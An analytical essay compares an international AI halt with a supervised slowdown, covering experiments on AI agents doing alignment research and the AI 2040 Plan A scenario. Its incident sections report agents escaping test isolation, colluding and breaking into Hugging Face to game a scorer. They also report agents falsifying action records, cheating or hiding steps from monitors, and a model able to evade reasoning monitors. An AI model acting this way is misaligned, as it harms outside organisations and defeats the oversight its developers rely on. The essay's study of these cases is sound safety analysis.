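Defenders of a halt doubt that there is a useful range of models between those too weak to help much and those too dangerous to use. An AI that only writes code for someone else's experiments is fairly easy to supervise, but one that does research from start to finish has to choose its own questions, revise its beliefs and plan over long periods. It would need the same abilities to outwit its supervisors. One defender thinks any AI that could do the whole job would be unacceptably dangerous at scale.

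A model could also mislead its supervisors without escaping or meaning any harm. Zvi quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who thinks people working with AIs on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. Soares suspects the honest answer is that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and he expects people to ignore that answer and keep going. A company that had spent ten years and a trillion dollars preparing for its next model would be unlikely to welcome its own AI's recommendation to give up.

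Carlsmith is more hopeful about the same problem and thinks the world has "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. People would have to learn to judge AI-produced research, including work that no experiment or formal proof can check. They would also have to prevent AIs from scheming against the research, or get good work out of them anyway, and have enough time, data, computing power and staff. Carlsmith suggests starting with work that experiments can check and using the results to help automate the conceptual work that they can't. Failure at any of this seems "unfortunately plausible" to him. The need for time is one reason to want an agreement.

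Even if a safe range of models exists, AI development might not stay within it for long. A commenter on Zvi's post doubts that governments could allow rapid progress from 2026 to 2040, with millions of AIs working at the level of top human experts, without superintelligence arriving long before 2040. If so, inspectors would have to restrict progress much more than the word "slowdown" suggests.

AI companies might also reach the limit of what is safe before anyone signs an agreement. The defender of the halt thought a deal would take at least a year, and more realistically three just to get started, by which time companies would basically have reached that limit. There is still no deal, and the models have become much stronger. If the models reach the limit before a deal is signed, both sides should recommend stopping there for the time being. But they would have to agree that the limit had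 been reached, and a developer whose control evaluations still looked good would say it hadn't.

### Separating safety from capability

An agreement that speeds up safety research has to keep that research from speeding up the rest of AI development, and past safety research has a poor record on this. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like the highly rated ones. Safety researchers helped develop the method to make models follow human wishes. It also turned erratic text generators into products that millions of people wanted to use, which brought in the money to build more powerful models.

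Safety research is hard to separate from research that makes models more capable, because a model that understands what its user wants is both better behaved and more useful. Tools for looking inside a model might reveal that it is lying, or that half its computation is unnecessary. Automating the research makes the problem worse. In 2026 Anthropic described teams of Claude-based researchers that propose ideas, run experiments and share their findings. The company gave them an alignment problem, but the same kind of team could presumably work on making models more capable.

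Even an accidental discovery could do lasting damage. *Why a research ban?*, an accompanying page for Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if somebody found out how to train powerful AI on consumer hardware, measures against superintelligence would have to become far more intrusive and would fail sooner. Research that led to such a discovery would make every kind of agreement more likely to collapse, including the one that permitted it.

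The critic concedes that governments would probably be bad at separating the two kinds of research, but still considers a general ban a mistake because it would slow alignment too much. Officials might do better to judge individual experiments rather than whole fields. For instance, they could let a team publish a test that catches deceptive models but require it to keep its method for training those models inside the facility. This would help, though the people best able to judge what a result reveals about training would often be the ones who wanted to publish it.

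A halt has the same problem. Raemon acknowledges that people could argue about whether studying models' inner workings counts as forbidden research. But mistakes matter less under a halt, as long as large training runs stay illegal, because a developer who learned a better method couldn't use it on a large scale. Under a slowdown, the developer could use it in the next run, which might be only months away.

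### Why not just allow exceptions?

Defenders of a halt say researchers could ask for whatever they need. One of them imagined a team at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that was stuck because its experiments needed a great deal of computing power. The team would apply to the international body, which would ask independent experts whether more compute was the only solution. If they said it was, the body could commission a data centre for the work. The same defender thought it obvious that governments would keep funding alignment research during a halt.

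On this view, the main difference is whether research on strong models is the agreement's purpose or an exception to it. The defender would put central control over AI first and doubts that anyone can guarantee the rapid progress the other side hopes for.

Treating the research as an exception would probably slow it down, even if the international body approved every good application. Researchers choose careers and companies build laboratories years before they know whether a particular experiment will get permission. Under MIRI's draft, either superpower could also veto an exception. A slowdown would need approvals too, but its officials would be failing at their job if good experiments waited for years. Officials running a halt might think the delay was safer.

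A negotiator could narrow the gap between a halt and a slowdown by writing deadlines and a research budget into the halt agreement. The body that reviews research requests might, for example, have 90 days to decide and have to give reasons for a refusal. If it approved most requests under those rules, the halt would be close to a slowdown.

### How much accident risk is speed worth?

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the risk of collapse, the speed of research and the risk of accidents affect each other.

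Suppose researchers need 30 years to solve alignment under a halt, and the agreement has a constant 5% risk of collapse per year. The chance that they finish before it collapses is e^(−0.05 × 30) = e^(−1.5), or about 22%. If supervised research on stronger models is three times as fast, they need only 10 years, and the chance of finishing rises to e^(−0.5), or about 61%.

But the stronger models might cause a catastrophe while researchers are studying them. The table adds a yearly risk of such an accident and shows whether success, collapse or an accident comes first.

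| Plan | Accident risk per year | Research finishes | Agreement collapses | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt, 30 years | 0% | 22% | 78% | 0% |
| Supervised research, 10 years | 0% | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| Supervised research, 10 years | 2% | 50% | 36% | 14% |
| Supervised research, 10 years | 5% | 37% | 32% | 32% |
| Supervised research, 10 years | 10% | 22% | 26% | 52% |

An accident risk of 10% a year cancels the whole gain. In general, if research goes *s* times as fast and the agreement has a yearly collapse rate of *c*, the two plans are equally likely to finish when the added accident rate is

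(*s* − 1) × *c*.

Here the break-even point is (3 − 1) × 5% = 10%. It doesn't depend on how long the research takes, so it is the same whether alignment is easy or hard. Difficulty does affect how much speeding up the research helps. If a halt needed only three years, its chance of finishing would already be 86%, and tripling the speed would raise that only to 95%.

The result depends heavily on the speed-up. If approvals added a year to every two-year project, research that would have been three times as fast would be only twice as fast, and the break-even accident rate would fall to 5%. If 25 of the 30 years were work that nobody could hurry, finishing everything else instantly would give a speed-up of only 1.2 and a break-even rate of 1% a year. People who think the hard part of alignment is slow conceptual work should therefore accept very little extra danger.

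The formula also assumes that both agreements are equally likely to collapse. With a speed-up of three, the slowdown can tolerate a combined risk of collapse and accident of up to 15% a year. If the slowdown were harder to police than a halt and had an 8% risk of collapse, the risk of accident could be at most 7%. If the benefits of better AI kept members in the agreement and cut the risk of collapse to 3%, the risk of accident could be as high as 12%.

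The most important omission is that an accident may be much worse than a collapse. In the table's last row, supervised research is just as likely to finish as the halt, but most of its failures are accidents. Governments might still negotiate a new agreement after a collapse, or developers might get lucky, but after a superintelligence escapes there may be nobody able to try again. Suppose the world has a 30% chance of a good outcome after a collapse and none after an accident. The halt's overall chance of a good outcome is 22.3% + 0.3 × 77.7%, or about 46%. Supervised research beats that only if its accident risk stays below roughly 5% a year, half the original break-even rate.

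A collapse might be worse after a slowdown than after a halt, because stronger AI would exist by then. Tom Davidson, in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compares the plan to a city that stops a fire outside its gates and then builds huge structures out of dry tinder to study and guide it. If the fire gets in, it will spread much faster than before. But a slowdown that collapsed after eight years would leave behind far more safety research than a halt that lasted as long. Which effect is larger depends on how useful that research would be to people who were racing again.

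Finally, the risk of an accident would probably be low at first, when models were only a little stronger than existing ones, and rise as they improved. That favours doing some supervised research early and stopping when the added danger outweighs the benefit of faster progress. But the authorities would need to recognise that point, and nobody can yet measure the annual risk of losing control of a model to within a few percentage points.

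### Nora Belrose's essay of 2023

An earlier form of the argument appeared in 2023, during the debate over a pause on models stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in an essay that such a pause would backfire. She saw alignment as trial and error, in which researchers watch how a model behaves, correct it and try again. A pause would leave them testing ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models, which she thought developers could already align pretty well.

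Belrose thought the history of alignment research supported her view. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and spent their time on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. She believed most of this work had turned out to be irrelevant to modern AI, and some of it misleading. She expected a pause to bring back the same conditions, in which plausible mistakes would become accepted doctrine because no experiment could correct them. She also considered alignment and capabilities research almost inseparable, but drew the opposite conclusion from MIRI's, arguing that stopping either would stop both.

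Belrose's claim about weaker models no longer fits the choice governments face. A halt now would leave researchers with systems far beyond GPT-4, including some that can do parts of the research themselves. She was probably right that stronger models would be useful to safety researchers, but companies have since built them, so a halt would set back research less than the pause she opposed. Her general point still partly holds, because even today's models may differ in important ways from those that researchers will eventually need to align.

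Her optimism about alignment has held up less well. She found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned, and expected AI to improve gradually enough for people to correct problems as they appeared. In 2026 autonomous AI agents carried out several serious hacking attacks. The attacks suggest that success with one generation of models is a poor guarantee for the next, though they don't show that she was wrong about GPT-4, which was a much weaker system. Belrose could cite this as a reason to study each new generation closely, but MIRI could also cite it as a reason not to build the next one.

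Belrose also warned of an overhang. If a pause covered software but not hardware, and chip performance for the price kept doubling every two and a half years, developers would have chips with 16 times the performance for the price after ten years. In *yams's shortform*, yams replies that AI progress has itself wildly accelerated chip manufacturing, so there would be even more chips without a pause. MIRI's draft also allows its council to limit chip production, which the pause proposals Belrose criticised mostly did not.

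She also feared that, even if governments could establish a global pause, the institutions enforcing it would raise the risk of a permanent global tyranny. This objection doesn't depend on the state of the technology. A slowdown would carry the risk of tyranny too, because it would need much the same monitoring of chips and would also give whoever controlled it access to stronger AI.

### Do the two sides want different things?

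Both sides expect people to build superintelligence eventually. MIRI's draft aims to prevent only its "premature" creation, and a defender of the halt noted that people at MIRI have said never building it would be a catastrophe. The critic is sympathetic to waiting until people have found ways to make themselves more intelligent. One defender saw little difference between the plans except in what governments should do once they had AI racing under control.

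That defender also doubts that a halt would be much harder to achieve than a slowdown, because a government that had carried out a whole slowdown plan would need only two or three further steps to reach a halt. The critic was also unsure that a halt would be harder to win support for. It might appeal more to people who dislike AI in general, since Plan A would automate large parts of the economy before handing control to AI.

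The plans could also follow one another. A commenter on Raemon's essay suggests a short shutdown to prepare for a slowdown. Soares can imagine the reverse, where a slowdown produces evidence alarming enough to persuade world leaders to shut everything down. He doubts Plan A would work as written, but thinks trying it doesn't look completely fatal.

The critic's most serious complaint is that MIRI has no good way to end its proposed halt, because the draft slows the practical safety research needed to resume. The defender answered that an international body could decide when to resume once researchers had produced credible safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The defender added that being more specific now would be false precision. The critic replied that if the body began approving development, the world would be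 back in a controlled slowdown.

The critic and MIRI still disagree about what a safety case has to prove. The critic thinks it only has to show that people can control a model. If a laboratory's monitors caught all 1,000 simulated attempts at sabotage, the critic might let it train a slightly stronger model at a closed site, even if nobody understood the existing model's actual goals. MIRI would want experts to agree, after years of successful results, that their alignment methods work on superintelligence, and the 1,000 tests would provide very little evidence of that.

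So the two sides could share a final aim and still give opposite instructions to the same laboratory on the first day of an agreement. A commenter on Raemon's essay considers the choice lopsided because a world that stops by mistake can improve its plans and start again, but may not get that chance if it proceeds by mistake. This is a strong reason for caution in any single decision, but a weaker reason to refuse every such request for 30 years. If the agreement collapses in that time, the world will face the same danger without the research it turned down.

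## Experiments on AI systems as safety researchers

The case for supervised research assumes that capable AI systems speed up alignment work and that people can contain the systems during that work. In 2026 researchers ran experiments to test whether the systems speed it up. The evidence on containment came mostly from accidents in which agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers.

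### Correcting faults that have a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to train bad behaviour out of smaller models. They picked ten behaviours that researchers could already measure with public benchmarks (standard scored tests).

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
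|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request wrapped in a trick prompt |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions that somebody has planted in a document |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
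| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Games the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It then posted the result on a shared leaderboard and looked at what the other agents had tried before starting again. Agents could repeat this cycle for up to 48 hours. The rules forbade them to train on test questions or to have a stronger model produce the training data.

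Each method was scored by how much of the gap between a model's original performance and a perfect score it closed. If training raised the share of cases in which a model told the truth from 40% to 85%, the method closed 45 of the 60 missing points and scored 75%. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the scores with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. A method that scored 80%, 80% and 10% on three benchmarks would get 40% overall, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. A method that left even one benchmark unimproved would get zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

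According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They developed their methods on models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights, tiny by current standards. The best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In separate week-long runs, the agents reduced all ten failures together in a model with 72 billion weights.

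Another experiment comes closer to what a laboratory would eventually want, which is a trusted model that can align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The comparison favours Sonnet, because it was working towards the audit that produced both numbers, while Anthropic's training had many other aims. The early version had also received some alignment training already. Still, Sonnet needed only about 2,400 training examples.

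### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

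Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could see how their ideas performed and revise them, while the human researchers could not. The study also reports the agents' best result from roughly 150 attempts, and picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved a score by three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. With four human ideas, it would be only about three points too high.

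The size of the agents' advantage also depends on which human score is used. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 85% with an average of 20% for six researchers' proposals, but it also reports that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. At least one person had therefore come fairly close without any trial runs. Since the agents generally needed hours to pass the best human idea, their early attempts were probably worse, and much of their advantage came from being able to try again. A fairer test would give the researchers the same feedback.

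Even so, it costs little to have an agent try again. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running one at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, excluding the training chips, less than a researcher's pay for one eight-hour day. A safety institute could afford to run such a search on every fault it knew how to measure.

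Chen and colleagues gave the agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs, and those runs did no better than 30 others in which the agents chose their own. The agents in both groups had read the human literature, however, and mostly refined what people had already discovered. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique. When Chen and colleagues left out the literature survey, the sycophancy score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they tried this only once.

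### Faults that nobody can measure yet

The failures that worry MIRI most have no benchmark, because nobody could safely test whether a superintelligent system would take over if it got the chance. People had already noticed and defined the ten failures in the study and built tests for them, which was a large part of the work.

A high score may not mean that the measured fault has gone, even in a small model that nobody suspects of scheming. A model trained on honesty tests might learn to recognise the tests instead of becoming more honest. Chen and colleagues guarded against this with unseen benchmarks and simulated conversations, and in their experiments on larger models they rejected methods that made a model more aware of being tested. They also found that when agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

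Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Anthropic's research blog first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title, which replaces "Reliably" with "Well-characterized", describes their findings better.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain how research without a reliable score could go wrong even if no AI tried to sabotage it. AI researchers could make systematic errors that neither people nor other AIs noticed, then use the results to argue convincingly that the next model was safe. For example, 50 experiments might all rest on the same mistaken assumption about how models represent their goals. The developers would then build the next model believing they had solved the problem, which is worse than knowing they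 had failed.

Carlsmith would automate experimental work first, and wants those automated researchers to improve the methods of checking. They could plant hidden faults in thousands of models and see which tools found them. That would make some unmeasurable problems measurable, and agents like Chen's might do this work well. But the planted faults would be ones that somebody had thought of, and a tool that finds them might miss a fault that arose by itself in a much stronger model.

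Research by AI agents may also slow down as the problems get harder. An agent can complete up to 96 half-hour training runs in 48 hours, but in that time it could not finish one experiment on a fault that appears only after a model has worked for five days. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

### Two questions without a score

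Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the same model, Opus 4.8, on research that had no score to improve. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect that the data reaching a model for tables no longer resembles its training data.

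For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, rented chips and access to the open web, but it could not see the original paper or look up a published answer. The paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the result as conference reviewers would.

Both papers failed badly, with the personas paper scoring 2 on a scale from 1 to 6 and the tables paper scoring 1. The graders objected to the choice of data and experiments, found little original work, and struggled with the writing. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent that wrote the tables paper had tried a few ways of detecting changed data from a model's inner workings, failed, and concluded that no such signal existed, which Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

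An agent doing alignment research could make the same mistake with much worse consequences. For example, it might try six times to find deception in a model, fail, and report that the model is honest.

The agents did much of the other work well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and used hundreds of hours of chip time without help, and their initial ideas resembled the authors' own. But when early tests of those ideas came out badly, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats, and never went back to look for a better approach. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers told both agents many times that their papers were not good enough, often for the reasons the human graders later gave, yet both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

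Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running on OpenAI's own software, and got much the same result. Unlike the others, this agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and had little left to test the one it chose.

Two questions are a very small sample, and neither was about how to align a dangerous system. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research, and developers have released better models since. However, METR later found that none of the tests designed by the models it used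 were useful, which suggests that the weakness remains.

The two studies used different software around the model, but their results probably differed mostly because the tasks did. Chen and colleagues told their agents what counted as success, while the agents in the other study had to decide what evidence would answer the question and when to give up on an idea.

The value of automated research therefore depends on how much of alignment resembles the first kind of work. If correcting measurable faults makes up 40% of the remaining work, and agents do it ten times as fast while everything else takes as long as before, the whole job takes 0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64 of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.6. By the earlier formula, with a 5% yearly risk of collapse, this speed-up justifies an added accident risk of only about 3% a year. Making the agents a thousand times as fast would barely change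 that figure.

A halt would not necessarily give up this speed-up either, since Opus 4.8 already exists. At the chip speed used earlier for MIRI's cluster limit, half an hour of training on one chip takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. All 1,601 methods in the main study would together take about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the 10²² at which MIRI's draft starts to require approval for a single run. Officials might object to a particular method, but the compute limits would not restrict this kind of research. The study is good evidence for using AI in safety research but much weaker evidence for building stronger AI to do it.

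### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they instead found ways to communicate, reached the internet, and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

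Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents had also misunderstood the scorer, so the attack did not improve their results. Some recognised that they were doing something wrong and refused to take part, but most of those on the board at the height of the attack joined in.

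OpenAI built the model behind most of the attack for internal research and never meant to release it. Supervised research would rely on much the same arrangement, but in this case withholding the model from release did not keep it contained.

OpenAI had run the test without many of the safeguards it puts on its products. It later found that the software and instructions around its public ChatGPT service could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure. It also thinks its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Both findings are encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made them. Safety researchers will also sometimes have to switch safeguards off to learn what a model can do without them.

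People had several chances to stop this earlier. An agent in training left the first unauthorised message on 12 May. Later that month, an OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access. In early July, security staff closed some of the routes the agents had been using, but the leaders of that response did not know about the message board, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

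A treaty body could learn from that by stationing an independent officer at each site with the power to stop a test. OpenAI has since tightened its rules, so that after the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It also paused some of its training. Wijk and colleagues did not assess these changes. They spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at a single week. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, though they say they noted any important removals.

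### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through 141,006 of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these tests, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environment had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

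The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected it, but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation and published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model realised its target was real and stopped. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign of progress but warns against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

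Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is probably fair, since it had given the models false information and told them to attack. But the incidents offer little reassurance about secure facilities, because a careful laboratory and a specialist contractor had unknowingly left a connection open for months. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a research programme with a million similar tests a year would have more than 40 such runs, and a stronger model might need only one of them to do serious harm.

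Neither company's record shows what would happen at a site with no outside connections. OpenAI's agents needed to install software, so they had access to an internal service that was itself online. A treaty body could cut every such link and copy in the necessary software by hand, but this would slow research. The incidents also don't show that the models had lasting goals of their own, since the models were trying to complete or cheat on the tests they had been given, but a model can do serious damage in pursuit of a test score.

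Such accidents could still happen during a halt, because researchers could keep testing existing models. But the models would stop getting stronger each year, so the people guarding them could catch up.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Much of what people know about these incidents comes from the models' chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning they write out before acting. A person or a second model can read this reasoning. Wijk and colleagues used it to work out why agents had joined the attack. It was especially valuable because some agents had been looking for ways to falsify the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some false entries, all on a small scale, but the agents had shown little interest in disguising their reasoning.

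Chen and colleagues also relied on written reasoning. A monitor read the work of their automated researchers and found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by luck. Others had copied the format of a test into their training data or tried to hide a forbidden step from the program that approved their plans. None of the study's best reported methods came from cheating, but the true rate of cheating could be higher than 2.4% because the monitor may have missed some cases. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning, but adds that this might not be true of future models.

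A month later, OpenAI reported that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than earlier models. The model's system card, which describes its risks, reports "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use its reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions.

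The finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so it shows that Astra can hide some misbehaviour, but not that it does so without being told to. Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Even so, a clean record is less informative to a supervisor if the model has learned to hide things.

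Astra uses looped transformers, which pass a model's calculations through the same layers several times so that it can do more of its thinking before it writes anything down. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than that other companies would copy the design and extend it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of AI, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

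An international agreement could help with this problem. A company that gives up a more efficient design to keep its models' reasoning readable will lose ground to rivals that don't, unless all of them have to follow the same rule. A treaty could make readable reasoning a condition for any research on stronger models. Inspectors would then need a way to measure readability that still worked on a model capable of writing one thing and computing another.

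## AI 2040: Plan A, a slowdown with open research

The AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, makes readable reasoning part of a much larger plan for supervised research. In the scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI development together, pause when their models match top human experts, and reach superintelligence in 2040. Without the deal, they would have reached it in 2030. The AI Futures Project recommends the plan and considers it plausible enough to aim for, but doesn't predict that governments will follow it.

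The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* names the scenario's six authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. The blogger Scott Alexander also contributed some of the text. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he explains that America makes only good decisions in the story, while other countries behave as the authors would expect them to in reality, including trying to thwart America when that benefits them. The scenario therefore tests whether a slowdown could work if one side ran it well, and is weak evidence that any government would run it well.

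### A deal between rivals

In the scenario, a series of alarming new models has convinced US officials by the late 2020s that they are losing control of events. They also believe that China will take the lead if they slow American companies down, so the president proposes joint regulation. Beijing accepts, partly because it has similar fears and partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

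One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought Plan A treated China too much as a single actor, because the deal might make ordinary Chinese citizens rich while weakening the party leaders who would have to sign it. Another commenter replied that those leaders would be in greater danger if the United States built superintelligence first, but conceded that they currently see AI as an ordinary economic and military technology and would have to change that view before this argument could persuade them.

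Under the deal described in hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, both countries first declare their computing infrastructure, then the whole world stops new training runs, and after long negotiations training resumes under joint rules. Other countries are more than observers but don't have a vote. They follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

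### Finding 98.5% of the chips

"AI 2040: Plan A" assumes that each government will cheat if it can. New chips are easier to control because only a few companies design and make them. Those companies would sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries would watch. To find existing chips, investigators would look for large data centres and then use sales records to trace the rest. The plan estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries would then move the chips into licensed data centres, called whitesites, where each side's auditors could see what the other side's chips were doing. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

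The missing 1.5% matters because a government could use it to build superintelligence in secret. In one branch of the scenario, China tries this with hidden computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s. The world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. If China owns 8% of them, its share before the deal according to the plan, 1.5% of its stock would be about 240,000, roughly half of what the branch assumes.

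A reader asked why a secret project would need more than ten years to do what the leading companies had been about to do in one. One author replied that computing power drives most AI progress, and the secret project would have about 1/200 of what legal research had been using. Alexander also reports an estimate of more than a decade. "AI 2040: Plan A" predicts that by 2040, lie detectors and better monitoring will have ruled out a hidden project altogether. Those inventions don't exist yet, so until they do, the plan relies on a secret project being as slow as estimated.

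### Progress through chips instead of methods

In the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek train stronger models in the monitored data centres, up to a ceiling that both countries raise together. They could reach a higher ceiling by using more chips or finding better methods. "AI 2040: Plan A" favours getting most of the progress from chips.

Plan A limits algorithmic progress mainly because it is harder to reverse than growth in computing hardware. Governments can switch off or destroy a data centre, but researchers can't forget a discovery. A discovery is also much more likely to leak to a hidden project. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the authors' reply to a critic who works at an AI company, calls these limits a key principle of the plan.

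A joint body, the Consortium, would decide which methods were too dangerous to use. Companies would choose their own approaches to alignment, and regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous research practices. Krier calls this central planning by a small elite. The authors reply that the plan would put more companies at the frontier and give more countries influence over the rules, and that it uses cap-and-trade schemes where it can. The Consortium would still have a lot of power, because its decisions about methods would determine which companies could build the next model.

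Another commenter doubts that officials could do this job at all, and imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training dataset. Some academics suspect that the company's model has become smarter. In this scenario, the American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined out of concern that an offshore computing cluster is harming fish. By the time the regulator has talked to its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have copied the technique. A month later, new tests suggest that models trained this way are more inclined to scheme, and the president has to persuade other leaders to give up a popular product.

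The commenter thinks such a system could slow progress in methods by a factor of two at most, and would trust governments much more to control physical objects such as chips and factories. Regulators in Plan A would have capable AI assistants, but the assistants couldn't make a foreign government reply to the regulators. "AI 2040: Plan A" accepts that some progress in methods would continue, and says alignment probably can't be solved without it.

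### Publishing the methods and keeping the weights

Plan A's most unusual rule is total research transparency. AI companies would have to publish nearly all their training code, along with their research ideas and some of their data. Most of the training data would stay in a closed database, which outsiders could examine only through AI systems. Companies would keep model weights private but give people access to the finished models.

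"AI 2040" argues that open research would let people outside the companies check what goes into the systems that are taking over the economy. A university researcher who suspected that a company had trained its model to favour the company's interests could read the training code. If regulators banned a method, anybody could examine the evidence and judge whether the ban was justified. The paper also presents transparency as a protection against tyranny. It points out that the American government can already inspect data centres and take control of companies if it chooses, but under the plan the public and foreign governments would see what it sees.

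AI 2040: Plan A argues that publishing the weights would do less for these purposes, because researchers mostly can't interpret them. It would also be more dangerous, because a terrorist group with a finished model needs relatively little computing power to remove its refusals, while a group with only the training code would have to train the whole model itself.

A commenter on the authors' reply disagreed about auditing, at least for current models, arguing that existing techniques for detecting when a model cheats on its tasks mostly work on the weights. The commenter added that companies often fail to find the cause of such cheating even in data they have studied closely, so outsiders reading the same code and data might not do much better.

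Transparency would also make research into new methods less profitable, since rivals would get every discovery free. Krier considers this a serious fault, while "AI 2040: Plan A" treats it as an advantage because its goal is fewer discoveries. However, researchers like to publish, and companies might recruit talented people more easily if their work no longer had to be secret. According to a commenter in the announcement's discussion, Dean found that point compelling when an interviewer raised it, and said that most of the slowdown in methods would have to come from regulation.

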